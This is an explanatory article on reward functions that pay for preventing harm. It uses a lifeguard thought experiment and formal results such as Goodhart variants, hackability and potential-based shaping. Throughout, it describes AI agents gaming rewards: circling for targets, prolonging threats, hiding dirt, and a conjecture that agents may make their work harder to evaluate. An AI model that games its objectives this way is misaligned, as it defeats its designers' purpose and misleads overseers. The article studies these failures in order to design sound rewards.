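# Rewards for preventing harm that can be met by causing it: how such objectives fail and how to design them

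## What it means to reward the prevention of harm

A prevented-harm score rises with the number of deaths, injuries or threats that someone claims to have prevented. Suppose a beach uses such a score to pay its lifeguard, so that she earns money only for each person she pulls out of the water. On a day when nobody gets into trouble, she earns nothing. If she pushes a swimmer off the pier and pulls him out, she gets paid, and she can do the same to other swimmers. Her pay rises while the beach becomes more dangerous than it would be without her. Economists call this a perverse incentive. AI researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking when a system scores well by the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose.

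Honest work would bring her very few points. In 2024 the lifeguards of the Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI), a British sea-rescue charity, rescued 2,721 people on more than 235 beaches, according to RNLI's *Factsheet 2025* (2025). That is about a dozen rescues per beach for the year, shared among everyone who worked there. A lifeguard with a pier and no scruples could pass that in an afternoon. (RNLI lifeguards draw wages. The pay scheme here is a thought experiment.)

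The closest published version of the lifeguard example uses a robot. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that adds up the value of each situation it passes through. A child in the water counts −0.2, because the child might not drown, and a rescued child counts 0.5. The robot scores 0 if it leaves the child on the bank and 0.3 if it pushes the child in and then rescues it, so a robot built to maximise the total will push the child in. The numbers are illustrative, and Yun and colleagues ran no experiment.

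In 1908 the New York Times carried a front-page story about a Newfoundland dog in Paris that got meat for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began knocking children in. Felton (2022) retells the story in *The Dog Who Kept Pushing Kids Into A River* and advises some skepticism. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses it as a parable about the objectives people give to AI systems, and the parable doesn't depend on the story being true.

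### Five terms

An **agent** is whatever acts to raise the score: a program, a robot, a firm or a person. Here it is the lifeguard.

The **reward function** is the rule that gives the agent a number for each state or event, and the agent tries to make the total large. The lifeguard's reward function gives 1 for a rescue and 0 for everything else, regardless of how the swimmer came to be in the water, presumably because its designer was picturing swimmers who get into trouble by themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens. A designer makes sure the reward produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but the agent then meets other situations. The paper suggests treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations they had in mind.

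A **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One policy is to watch the water, warn people off the rocks and go in when somebody is struggling. Another is to push somebody in whenever nobody is struggling. The reward function ranks the two policies by the points the agent earns under each.

The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. An agent that gets r₀ now, r₁ a step later and r₂ a step after that values the stream at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . If a step is an hour and γ is 0.9, rescuing a swimmer who will get into trouble in five hours without being pushed is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 of a point, while rescuing a swimmer who is in the water now is worth a full point. So the lifeguard has a reason to push a swimmer in even when this only makes a rescue happen sooner and adds none to the day's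 total.

A lifeguard who earns one point per rescue would not behave better if she were more patient, that is, if her discount factor γ were higher. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability in any hour that somebody gets into trouble unaided, which is a generous estimate. The watchful policy is then worth 0.2/(1 − γ) points, and the policy of pushing one person in every hour is worth 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, these are 2 and 10 points, and pushing is worth five times as much whatever γ is.

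The **baseline** is what the scorer assumes would happen without the agent's action. For the lifeguard, it could be an empty chair, a less attentive colleague or a warning sign. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also uses a baseline to assess harm, comparing what an AI agent does with a default action such as leaving a patient untreated. The lifeguard's reward function has no baseline. It rewards her for pulling a swimmer out, whatever would have happened to the swimmer without her. If the baseline were an empty chair, she would earn nothing for rescuing the swimmer she pushed in, because without her the swimmer would have stayed out of the water.

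### Counting what did not happen

The obvious fix is to compare the harm that occurs with a baseline, the harm that would have occurred without the preventive work. This baseline is hard to establish because nobody can directly count the deaths that did not occur. In a talk reported by the epidemiology newsletter EpiMonitor, Harvey Fineberg listed "We count what occurs, not what does not" as the first reason why prevention is a hard sell.

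Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem its exact form. Take a unit u, here one swimmer. Let t be the treatment (the lifeguard goes in) and c the control (she stays in her chair), and let Y be 1 if the swimmer is alive an hour later and 0 if not. The swimmer has two potential outcomes, Y(u, t) and Y(u, c), and the effect of the rescue is the difference

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

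The difference is 1 if the rescue saved a life and 0 if the swimmer would have made it back anyway. But the lifeguard either goes in or does not, so an observer sees only the outcome with a rescue or the outcome without one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Holland allows two ways to deal with the missing outcome, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can test. An observer can assume that the world is stable enough to infer what would otherwise have happened. Someone who flicks a light switch, for example, is fairly sure that the room would have stayed dark, but only because lights rarely come on by themselves. Or the observer can estimate the average effect, rather than the effect in a single case, by comparing people who got the treatment with people who did not.

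When a lifeguard rescues a swimmer who is floating face down, hardly anybody doubts that the swimmer would otherwise have drowned. It is less clear what a lifeguard prevents by telling a boy to move away from a rip current. The boy would probably have been fine without the warning. Out of many thousands of such boys, a few would have died, but nobody can know which ones.

The RNLI's counts fall sharply as the test for preventing harm gets stricter. For 2024, its factsheet gives 2,352,483 preventative actions by lifeguards, 2,721 people rescued and 85 lives saved, counting a life as saved only if the person would have died without help from the RNLI, the emergency services or a third party. There were about 865 preventative actions for each rescue, and 32 rescues for each life saved. *Lifeguard Effectiveness* (Branche and Stewart, 2001), a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and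 Prevention, also gives scores of preventative actions for every rescue. Preventative actions are small things, such as telling a paddleboarder to move or explaining the tide. RNLI lifeguard manager Peter Dawes estimates that prevention is around 95% of the job.

Pay per rescue gives nothing for that 95%. It even discourages warnings, because each swimmer the lifeguard warns off the rocks is one she can no longer earn a point for rescuing. A lifeguard who would never push anyone in still has a reason to say less and wait. This is probably the more likely failure, because pushing someone off a pier is a crime that people may witness, while keeping quiet about the tide is hard to notice.

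Someone also has to judge what would have happened without the rescue, and the rescuer is often best placed to do it. Sail-World reports that after every launch, the lifeboat's coxswain records on a form whether the crew saved any lives, and headquarters then double-checks it. This seems sensible for a charity's records, but it would be much less reliable if the coxswain's pay depended on the answer.

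### Events, states and differences

A designer who wants fewer drownings can reward an event (a rescue), a state (people alive and safe) or a difference from a forecast (fewer deaths than expected). Most of the ways such rewards go wrong depend on this choice.

Events such as rescues are the easiest to reward because people can observe them and no baseline is needed. Their weakness is that they become more frequent as danger increases. RNLI lifeguards saved 85 lives in 2024 and, by the RNLI's later count, 117 in 2025. The lifeguards may have worked better in 2025, or more people may have got into difficulty. The RNLI said a poor summer probably explained the low number of incidents in 2024.

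A state is a condition of the world at a given time, such as everybody on this beach being alive and unhurt. A lifeguard rewarded for this state gains nothing by pushing someone into the water, since that person was safe before and is at best safe afterwards. *American Lifeguard Rescue and Drowning Statistics for Beaches*, published by the United States Lifesaving Association (USLA), gives a figure of roughly this type. It uses ten years of attendance estimates and recorded deaths to put the chance of drowning on a visit to a beach guarded by USLA affiliates at 1 in 18 million. Such a figure doesn't show how much of the safety the lifeguards produced, because a shallow, sheltered beach would have few drownings without them and a beach with no visitors would have none.

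A score that seems to value a state can actually reward an event. Yun and colleagues blame the robot nanny's behaviour on attaching value to single states, and conclude that a score should consider the whole sequence and who was responsible for it. But their robot gets 0.5 for a child who is dry after a rescue and 0 for a child who was dry all along, so the score rewards the rescue. If the robot had got the same score for any dry child, it would have gained nothing from the child going into the water and being rescued.

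Ratios can have the same problem. Branche and Stewart report that guarded American beaches had one drowning for every 2,004 rescues in the 1960s and one for every 4,832 in the 1990s, which they count as an improvement. It may well be one, but the ratio would also improve if lifeguards pushed people into the water and then rescued them all.

Paying for a difference comes closest to what the designer wants, because it gives credit only for preventing harm that would otherwise have happened. Epidemiologists' standard measure of this is the prevented fraction for the population, which *Use of the prevented fraction for the population to determine deaths averted* defines as the proportion of a disease or of deaths that a protective factor has averted. If a share p of people have the protection and their risk is R times that of the unprotected, the fraction is p(1 − R). Suppose 60% of swims take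 place on guarded beaches, at a quarter of the risk of an unguarded swim. Then lifeguards avert 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, of the drownings that would happen if no beach had lifeguards. This calculation assumes that guarded swimmers would otherwise have faced the same risk as unguarded ones, which is doubtful if towns put their lifeguards at the most dangerous beaches.

The data that formula needs may not exist either. Branche and Stewart found no national data on drownings at unguarded American beaches, so they used individual cases instead. One is Ocean Beach in San Francisco, which lost its occasional lifeguard patrols in the early 1990s. Seven people drowned there in the late spring and early summer of 1998, more than in the previous six years combined. Lifeguards arrived before the summer of 1999, and Branche and Stewart record no drownings after that. The lifeguards save seven lives a year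 if the baseline is 1998, but at most one a year if it is the six years before.

Health programmes have the same problem on a larger scale. *Lives saved by Global Fund-supported HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programs* estimates that tuberculosis treatment backed by the Global Fund, an international financing body, had saved 1.63 million lives by the end of 2007 compared with no treatment, but 408,000 compared with treatment of another kind. McCoy, Jensen and colleagues (2013), in *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives*, criticised the importance that such totals had gained. Fund staff Low-Beer, Komatsu and Kunii (2013) replied in *Saving Lives in Health* that saving lives is among the most compelling reasons to give health aid. Both points seem right. The difference a programme makes is what is worth paying for, but the estimate of that difference changes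 by a factor of four depending on what is assumed would have happened otherwise.

We can compare the three kinds of pay using a hypothetical season in which a beach gets 100,000 visits, the town forecasts two drownings, and nobody drowns.

| What the lifeguard does | Event: rescues | State: visits that end safely | Difference: forecast deaths minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, and rescues when needed | 12 | 100,000 | 2 |
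| Also pushes 40 people in and saves them all | 52 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Warns people early, so that fewer need rescue | 4 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Watches, and talks the town into forecasting five deaths | 12 | 100,000 | 5 |

Paying per rescue rewards a lifeguard who pushes people in and penalises one who warns them. Paying for a difference rewards one who manipulates the forecast. The state score is the same in every row, so neither trick helps, but the town also can't use it to decide which lifeguard to keep. If one of the 40 drowns after all, the state score and the difference each drop by one, while the lifeguard paid per rescue still collects 51 points.

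Scores like these are widely used. Employers set safety targets, often in workplaces where, as ISHN's *What behavior really gets rewarded* observes, productivity has clear measures but safety has only vague ones. Health programmes report lives saved. Governments have paid bounties on pests and issued credits for avoided emissions. Developers also give AI agents a goal and let them work out how to reach it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent may choose a plan with a subgoal its users would reject, either without recognising the conflict or because the plan still earns the most reward.

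## Writing the score down and listing the ways to raise it

A town that pays for the difference between expected and actual harm can write its prevented-harm score as a subtraction:

score = baseline harm − recorded harm, or S = B − R.

An audit can start here, because an agent raises S only by moving something on the right-hand side. Recorded harm breaks down further. Let n be the number of people who face the danger, p the risk to each of them, and c the share of the resulting harm that reaches the record under the right heading. Then R = c × n × p, and

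S = B − cnp.

In an invented example, a stretch of coast gets a million visits a year. The town forecasts ten drownings, four people drown, and all four deaths are recorded, so the lifeguard service scores 6. It has five ways to score 8.

| What the service does | What moves | People who drown |
|---|---|---|
| Watches better and warns earlier | p falls from 4 to 2 per million | 2 |
| Pushes two people in and rescues them, and the town counts each rescue as a drowning averted | B rises by 2 | 4, or more if a rescue fails |
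| Closes half the beaches | n falls to 500,000 | 2 |
| Talks the town into a higher forecast | B rises from 10 to 12 | 4 |
| Records two of the drownings as heart attacks | c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 4 |

The town had the first row in mind. Closing beaches is sometimes right too, for instance in a storm, but it makes the people still swimming no safer. Any other way of reducing the number of swimmers, including killing them by means other than drowning, earns the same two points.

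Pushing people in earns nothing if the town fixed its forecast in the spring, because B stays at 10 and R stays at 4 at best. It earns points if the town sets a new baseline for each incident. Once a swimmer is struggling, the expected harm without a rescue is one death, and a rescue reduces that to zero, so the incident adds a point. Pay per rescue therefore uses the same subtraction but sets the baseline after the push.

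The five rows cover every term in the formula, but each row stands for many possible acts. Changing the record could mean misfiling a death, redrawing the boundary of the beach or, for a program, overwriting the file that holds the score.

### Trained agents on the same routes

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 cases of AI agents gaming their objectives. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

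The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

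*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that a designer can't judge a reward function apart from its environment. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path makes sense if the items vanish for good, but if they come back, the agent can keep collecting the same ones for more reward.

The boat's targets posed no danger, and the game restored them without the agent's help. Dharna and colleagues also report a case closer to the lifeguard's. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemies' health or shields. One type of enemy regrows its shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, says that agents that could have killed these enemies let the shields recover and then shot at them again. The agents kept alive a threat they had not created because attacking it again brought them more reward.

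*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a thought experiment about creating the threat outright, in which a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make messes. The same paper describes a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Osei (2026) built a toy version of this second robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug, and a simple sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty.

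Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy of covering dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units of dirt. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's count in a single layout. The network covered two patches of dirt, delivered none, and ended with a score of 23.

In this grid, dirt leaves the sensor's count only when the robot puts it in the bin, covers it with a rug or keeps holding it, so the rise in the score exactly equals the honest deliveries plus the two kinds of cheating. Osei deducted two points from a second agent for each instance of cheating and gave it demonstrations of honest cleaning. That agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. (The figures contain an error, because both agents finish on 23, apparently from the same start, yet one gained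 two points and the other three.) The sum is exact because Osei designed a world where only three things can happen to dirt, and nobody can make such a complete list for a beach.

### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, using a regulator, here the town, that has a goal G but acts on a measure M.

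*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, then choosing the highest M also selects for large errors. Suppose beaches average two drownings a year, with a variance of about 2 from chance and 0.25 from real differences between lifeguards. If one lifeguard's beach has two fewer drownings than average, the best estimate of her own effect is 2 × 0.25/2.25, or about 0.22 fewer drownings, so a prize for the best record would mostly reward luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone.

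*Extremal* Goodhart happens when someone pushes M far beyond the range in which it tracked G. A lifeguard who gives 30 warnings a day probably runs a safer beach than one who gives 10, but one who gives 2,000 is too busy giving warnings to watch the water.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between M and G. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of Goodhart metric manipulation.

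*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The regulator may create the problem by paying that party according to M. The party then looks for a cause of M that the regulator ignored or took as fixed, and changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect, after a story they describe as "supposed", in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

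Once the town pays lifeguards by the score, all four harmful routes are adversarial, so a more useful distinction is which of the other mechanisms the lifeguard uses in each.

Pushing and rescuing is a normal cobra effect that works through causal Goodhart. The town treated the number of swimmers in trouble as fixed, but the lifeguard changed it. Talking up the forecast and misfiling deaths are metric manipulation, because they change the score without changing the number of drownings. If the service collects ten honest forecasts and submits the highest, it is exploiting noise, which is regressional Goodhart. Emptying the beach is the hardest to classify because it is both causal and extremal. It is causal because the service changes n, and extremal because the score reaches its maximum when there are no swimmers, where a low drowning count no longer indicates safety.

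The four varieties of Goodhart's Law fit less well when the agent is a program. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, a post that tries to match AI failures to the varieties, puts the boat race under extremal Goodhart, because circling lies outside the situations the reward was meant for. By that reasoning, a robot that pushes children into the water is also an extremal case. The post describes the place of adversarial Goodhart as unclear, since an adversary can use any of the other three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies "adversarial" to any policy that actively manipulates its own proxy. So the label depends partly on whether one thinks of a trained robot as the town's tool or as a second party. An auditor can probably leave this undecided, because it is easier to see which term of the formula changed, and knowing that is more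 useful for choosing a repair.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for when a proxy can lead an agent astray. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true objective are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

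J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The proxy and the true objective rank these two policies in opposite order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the reverse case, an unhackable pair of proxy and true reward, in which a policy change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Suppose the proxy gives one point per rescue and the true objective is minus the number of drownings. A watchful lifeguard makes 12 rescues in a season, and on average 0.1 people drown on her beach. A second lifeguard does the same work but also pushes 40 people in, each with a 1% chance of drowning before he reaches them. He averages 51.6 rescues (12 + 39.6) and 0.5 drownings (0.1 + 0.4). A third warns people early, so fewer need rescuing.

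| Lifeguard | Proxy: rescues | True objective: minus drownings |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | 12 | −0.1 |
| Watches, and pushes and rescues | 51.6 | −0.5 |
| Warns early | 4 | −0.05 |

The proxy ranks the second lifeguard above the first, but the true objective ranks him below her, so pay per rescue is hackable. It would be hackable even if nobody ever pushed anyone, because the proxy and the true objective also rank the first and third lifeguards in opposite orders.

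If nobody the second lifeguard pushed in drowned, both lifeguards would score −0.1 on the true objective, and the pair would no longer meet the definition. The town would presumably still object to the pushing, in which case its true objective should count fright and risk as well as drownings.

Whether a score is hackable depends on the set of policies as well as the rewards. If the town forecasts two drownings and pays for the forecast minus the actual number, the score ranks all three lifeguards as the true objective does. But a fourth lifeguard who lets one person drown and talks the town into forecasting five would score 5 − 1 = 4, while the watchful lifeguard scores 1.9. Including her makes the score hackable again under the same pay rule. A designer therefore needs to list the ways to raise the score before applying the definition, since each one suggests policies to include.

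A proxy can leave some things out without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true objective. If it rewards only the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true objective (1 to 2). As a rule of thumb, omissions are safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

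This stops working when the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the true objective is not constant, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all such policies only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. Roughly, a policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward function. If the proxy's weights point in even a slightly different direction from the true ones, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change. Over a finite set of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

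Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or the agent will never find the second policy. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable merely because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change. As evidence of how often hacking happens, they cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

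### Gaming as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) go further and argue that an optimised agent will settle on some gaming. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Their main result assumes that the quality of the work has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited.

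Let wᵢ be how much dimension i matters to the designer and rᵢ how much the evaluation rewards it. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how much the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the designer's own purpose. The agent then behaves as if it weighted an evaluated dimension by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one by (1 − λ)wᵢ. Effort improves quality with diminishing returns.

Suppose a lifeguard divides ten hours between being ready for rescues and giving warnings. The two matter equally (w = 1 for both), and the quality of each is the square root of the hours she spends on it. The best split is five hours each, for a total quality of 4.47. The town evaluates only rescues, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, her effective weights are 1 for rescues and 0.5 for warnings, so she spends eight hours on rescues and two on warnings, and the total falls to 4.24. If λ is 0.9, she spends about six minutes on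 warnings and the total falls to 3.46.

Wang and Huang prove that the direction of this result holds generally. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated dimension, and puts in strictly less if both the ideal plan and the agent's plan give every dimension some effort. The result fails if quality has only one dimension, if the evaluation covers every dimension, or if the agent ignores the evaluation.

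A second result, about agents with many tools, also assumes that some pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality. With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If α is 0.1, ten tools give at least 14.5 dimensions and a hundred tools give at least 595. Evaluators who can cover one dimension per tool would cover at most 69% of the dimensions with ten tools and at most 17% with a hundred. But this count doesn't weight dimensions by importance, and an evaluation that covers 17% of them might include the ones that could kill somebody.

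In this model, a lifeguard can't create a danger by pushing a swimmer off a pier. Effort is always zero or more, and extra effort always improves quality, so the worst she can do to an unmeasured dimension is neglect it. The theorem therefore supports the failure by neglect, in which she stops warning people about the tide because warnings earn nothing. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, which would be a way of changing the record. They give only a partial proof of this, and it still wouldn't involve creating a danger.

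### What the Goodhart label does not predict

Most Goodhart failures don't give the agent a reason to cause the harm that the measure was supposed to reduce. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a scoring model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. An agent that optimises this score writes longer answers that are no better. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such failures in today's large models rarely look like a collapse; more often, the model learns to look good under evaluation. Similarly, if a town paid lifeguards for hours in the chair, the proxy would be a bad one, because lifeguards might sleep on duty and people might drown. But it would not give any lifeguard a reason to cause a drowning.

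Some theoretical results predict that optimising a measure can damage the goal it stands for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. It proves that which law applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the strong version as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the measure leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A less capable agent can still do some good with the same proxy.

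But these results don't show which harm will occur. A lifeguard service could fail its town by emptying the beaches, falsifying the record or throwing people off the pier, and strong Goodhart would describe each equally well.

To predict the pushing, one has to look at how the score pays. Suppose the agent earns r for removing a danger, the score charges it d for creating one, and creating one costs it k in effort and risk of punishment. If a rescue fails with probability q, and the delay is too short for discounting to matter, then creating a danger and removing it is worth

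(1 − q)r − d − k.

The agent gains by repeating the push for as long as its value is positive. Under pay per rescue, r is 1 and d is 0, so with a 1% chance of failure each push is worth 0.99 − k. For a human lifeguard, k is large because it includes prison and presumably guilt, but for a program it may be close to zero. Under pay per hour in the chair, r is 0, so a push never earns anything, however hard the agent optimises. If a town raises r because it values human life highly, it makes pushing more profitable.

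## Charging for danger created as well as crediting rescue

A town that pays a lifeguard r for each rescue can also charge her d for each person she puts in danger. Pushing someone in is then worth (1 − q)r − d − k to her, so she still profits from it if d is less than (1 − q)r − k. The robot nanny imagined by Yun and colleagues already loses 0.2 for a child in the water, but this is less than the 0.5 it gains for rescuing one.

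### Paying on arrival or at every step

If the robot receives each of those two numbers once, on entering the corresponding state, one push and rescue give it a net reward of 0.3. It can repeat them any number of times, so ten rounds give 3.0.

Now suppose the robot collects 0.5 at every step when the child is dry, even if the child has never been near the water. The designer hasn't changed either number. Two dry steps earn 1.0. A step in the water followed by a dry one earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the push leaves the robot 0.7 worse off than if the child had stayed dry, and each further step in the water adds another 0.7 to the loss. In Yun and colleagues' averages for whole histories, rescuing the child and going home also scores higher (0.27) than rescuing it, pushing it back in and rescuing it again (0.15).

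AI textbooks have warned about this mistake for decades. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, remark in a footnote that a clever agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up will bring in a load each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a cleaning robot that dumps its dirt back on the floor to clean it again. The chapter suggests awarding a point for each clean square at each time step instead.

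The chapter's robot runs for 1,000 steps in a world of two squares. Suppose both squares start dirty, and the robot can dump dirt as well as suck it up. A robot that only cleans picks up two loads in three steps and then stops. A robot that cleans both squares and then repeatedly dumps one load and sucks it up again picks up 500 loads. With one point per clean square per step, the robot that only cleans scores 1,998 and the one that dumps scores 1,499.

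Paying for a state, such as swimmers being safe, is harder to administer than paying for rescues. Russell and Norvig concede that judging how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt collected. A town can count rescues from a logbook, but it would have to watch the whole beach to know who is safe at every moment. Different patterns of work can also produce the same average over time. *Intelligent Agents* notes that a robot doing a mediocre job all day can match one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. Similarly, a lifeguard who is half attentive all day might score the same as one who is excellent but leaves the beach for lunch.

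### Rewarding progress

Rewarding only the end result also makes it harder for a program to learn by trial and error. A program that starts by acting at random may take a very long time to complete its first rescue, and until then it gets no signal that heading towards the swimmer was a good start. Designers therefore add rewards for steps in the right direction, a method called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions.

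Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the half that led away. If the reward had been proportional to how many metres closer the bicycle got to a distant goal, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres would have earned the reward for 60 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ended where it started.

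Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a short track. Each move earns a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1. Each round trip therefore earns 1, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can move back and forth between two points until its total exceeds any reward for reaching the goal.

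Pay per rescue has the same gap, because it rewards the move towards safety and charges nothing for the move away from it.

### Potential-based rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer first chooses a **potential function**, Φ, which attaches a number to each state, with higher numbers for better states. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the designer adds

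F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to whatever reward the agent already gets, where γ is the discount factor. An improvement brings in money and a deterioration costs money on the same scale.

On Klassen's track, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 at successive points, and 9 at the goal. With γ equal to 1, a move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back therefore earns −2 in total, the same as if the designer had added nothing.

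To see why this works on every route, add up the extra payments over three moves, from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃, discounting each payment once more than the one before:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The credit for reaching s₁ cancels the charge for leaving it, and the same happens at s₂. After T moves, this telescoping sum leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started, where it ended and how long it took, but not on its route. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. A hiker who earned a pound for each metre climbed and paid a pound for each metre descended couldn't make money on a walk that ended where it began.

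If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Over an infinite future, the extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent can't choose its starting state, so the extra rewards change every policy's total by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

This gives the theorem. Let R be the original reward function. A policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R, regardless of how actions lead to new states. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount. This matters because training seldom produces an exactly optimal policy. If γ equals 1, the proof requires every policy to be certain to reach a final state that the agent can never leave, where it receives no further reward and Φ is 0. *Reward Shaping* credits Porteus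 with a similar result in 1975.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds a reward that is not a potential difference, then in some environment it can make the agent prefer a policy that was not optimal before. Their proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. For γ below 1, Jenner and colleagues proved the converse with a weaker assumption. The designer may rule out some moves in advance, as long as, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions could lead to them, so the agent might control which one follows.

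A bonus per rescue fails this test, because going from safety into the water and back adds a positive amount. Such a bonus may still be harmless if the agent can't create the need for a rescue, as with a drone that can drop a life ring but can't touch or influence anyone. But the designer would have to be sure of that, and a lifeguard can get more people into trouble without pushing them in, for example by keeping quiet about the tide. With a potential difference, her silence earns nothing extra, because her reward falls by the same amount however a swimmer gets into trouble.

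### Indifference is the most that equal charging can achieve

In this example, the robot nanny's potential is 1 when the child is safe and 0 when the child is in the water, γ is 0.9, and the shaping reward is its only reward.

| What the robot does | First step | Second step, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the child safe | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Pushes the child in, then rescues it | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.81 | −0.19 |
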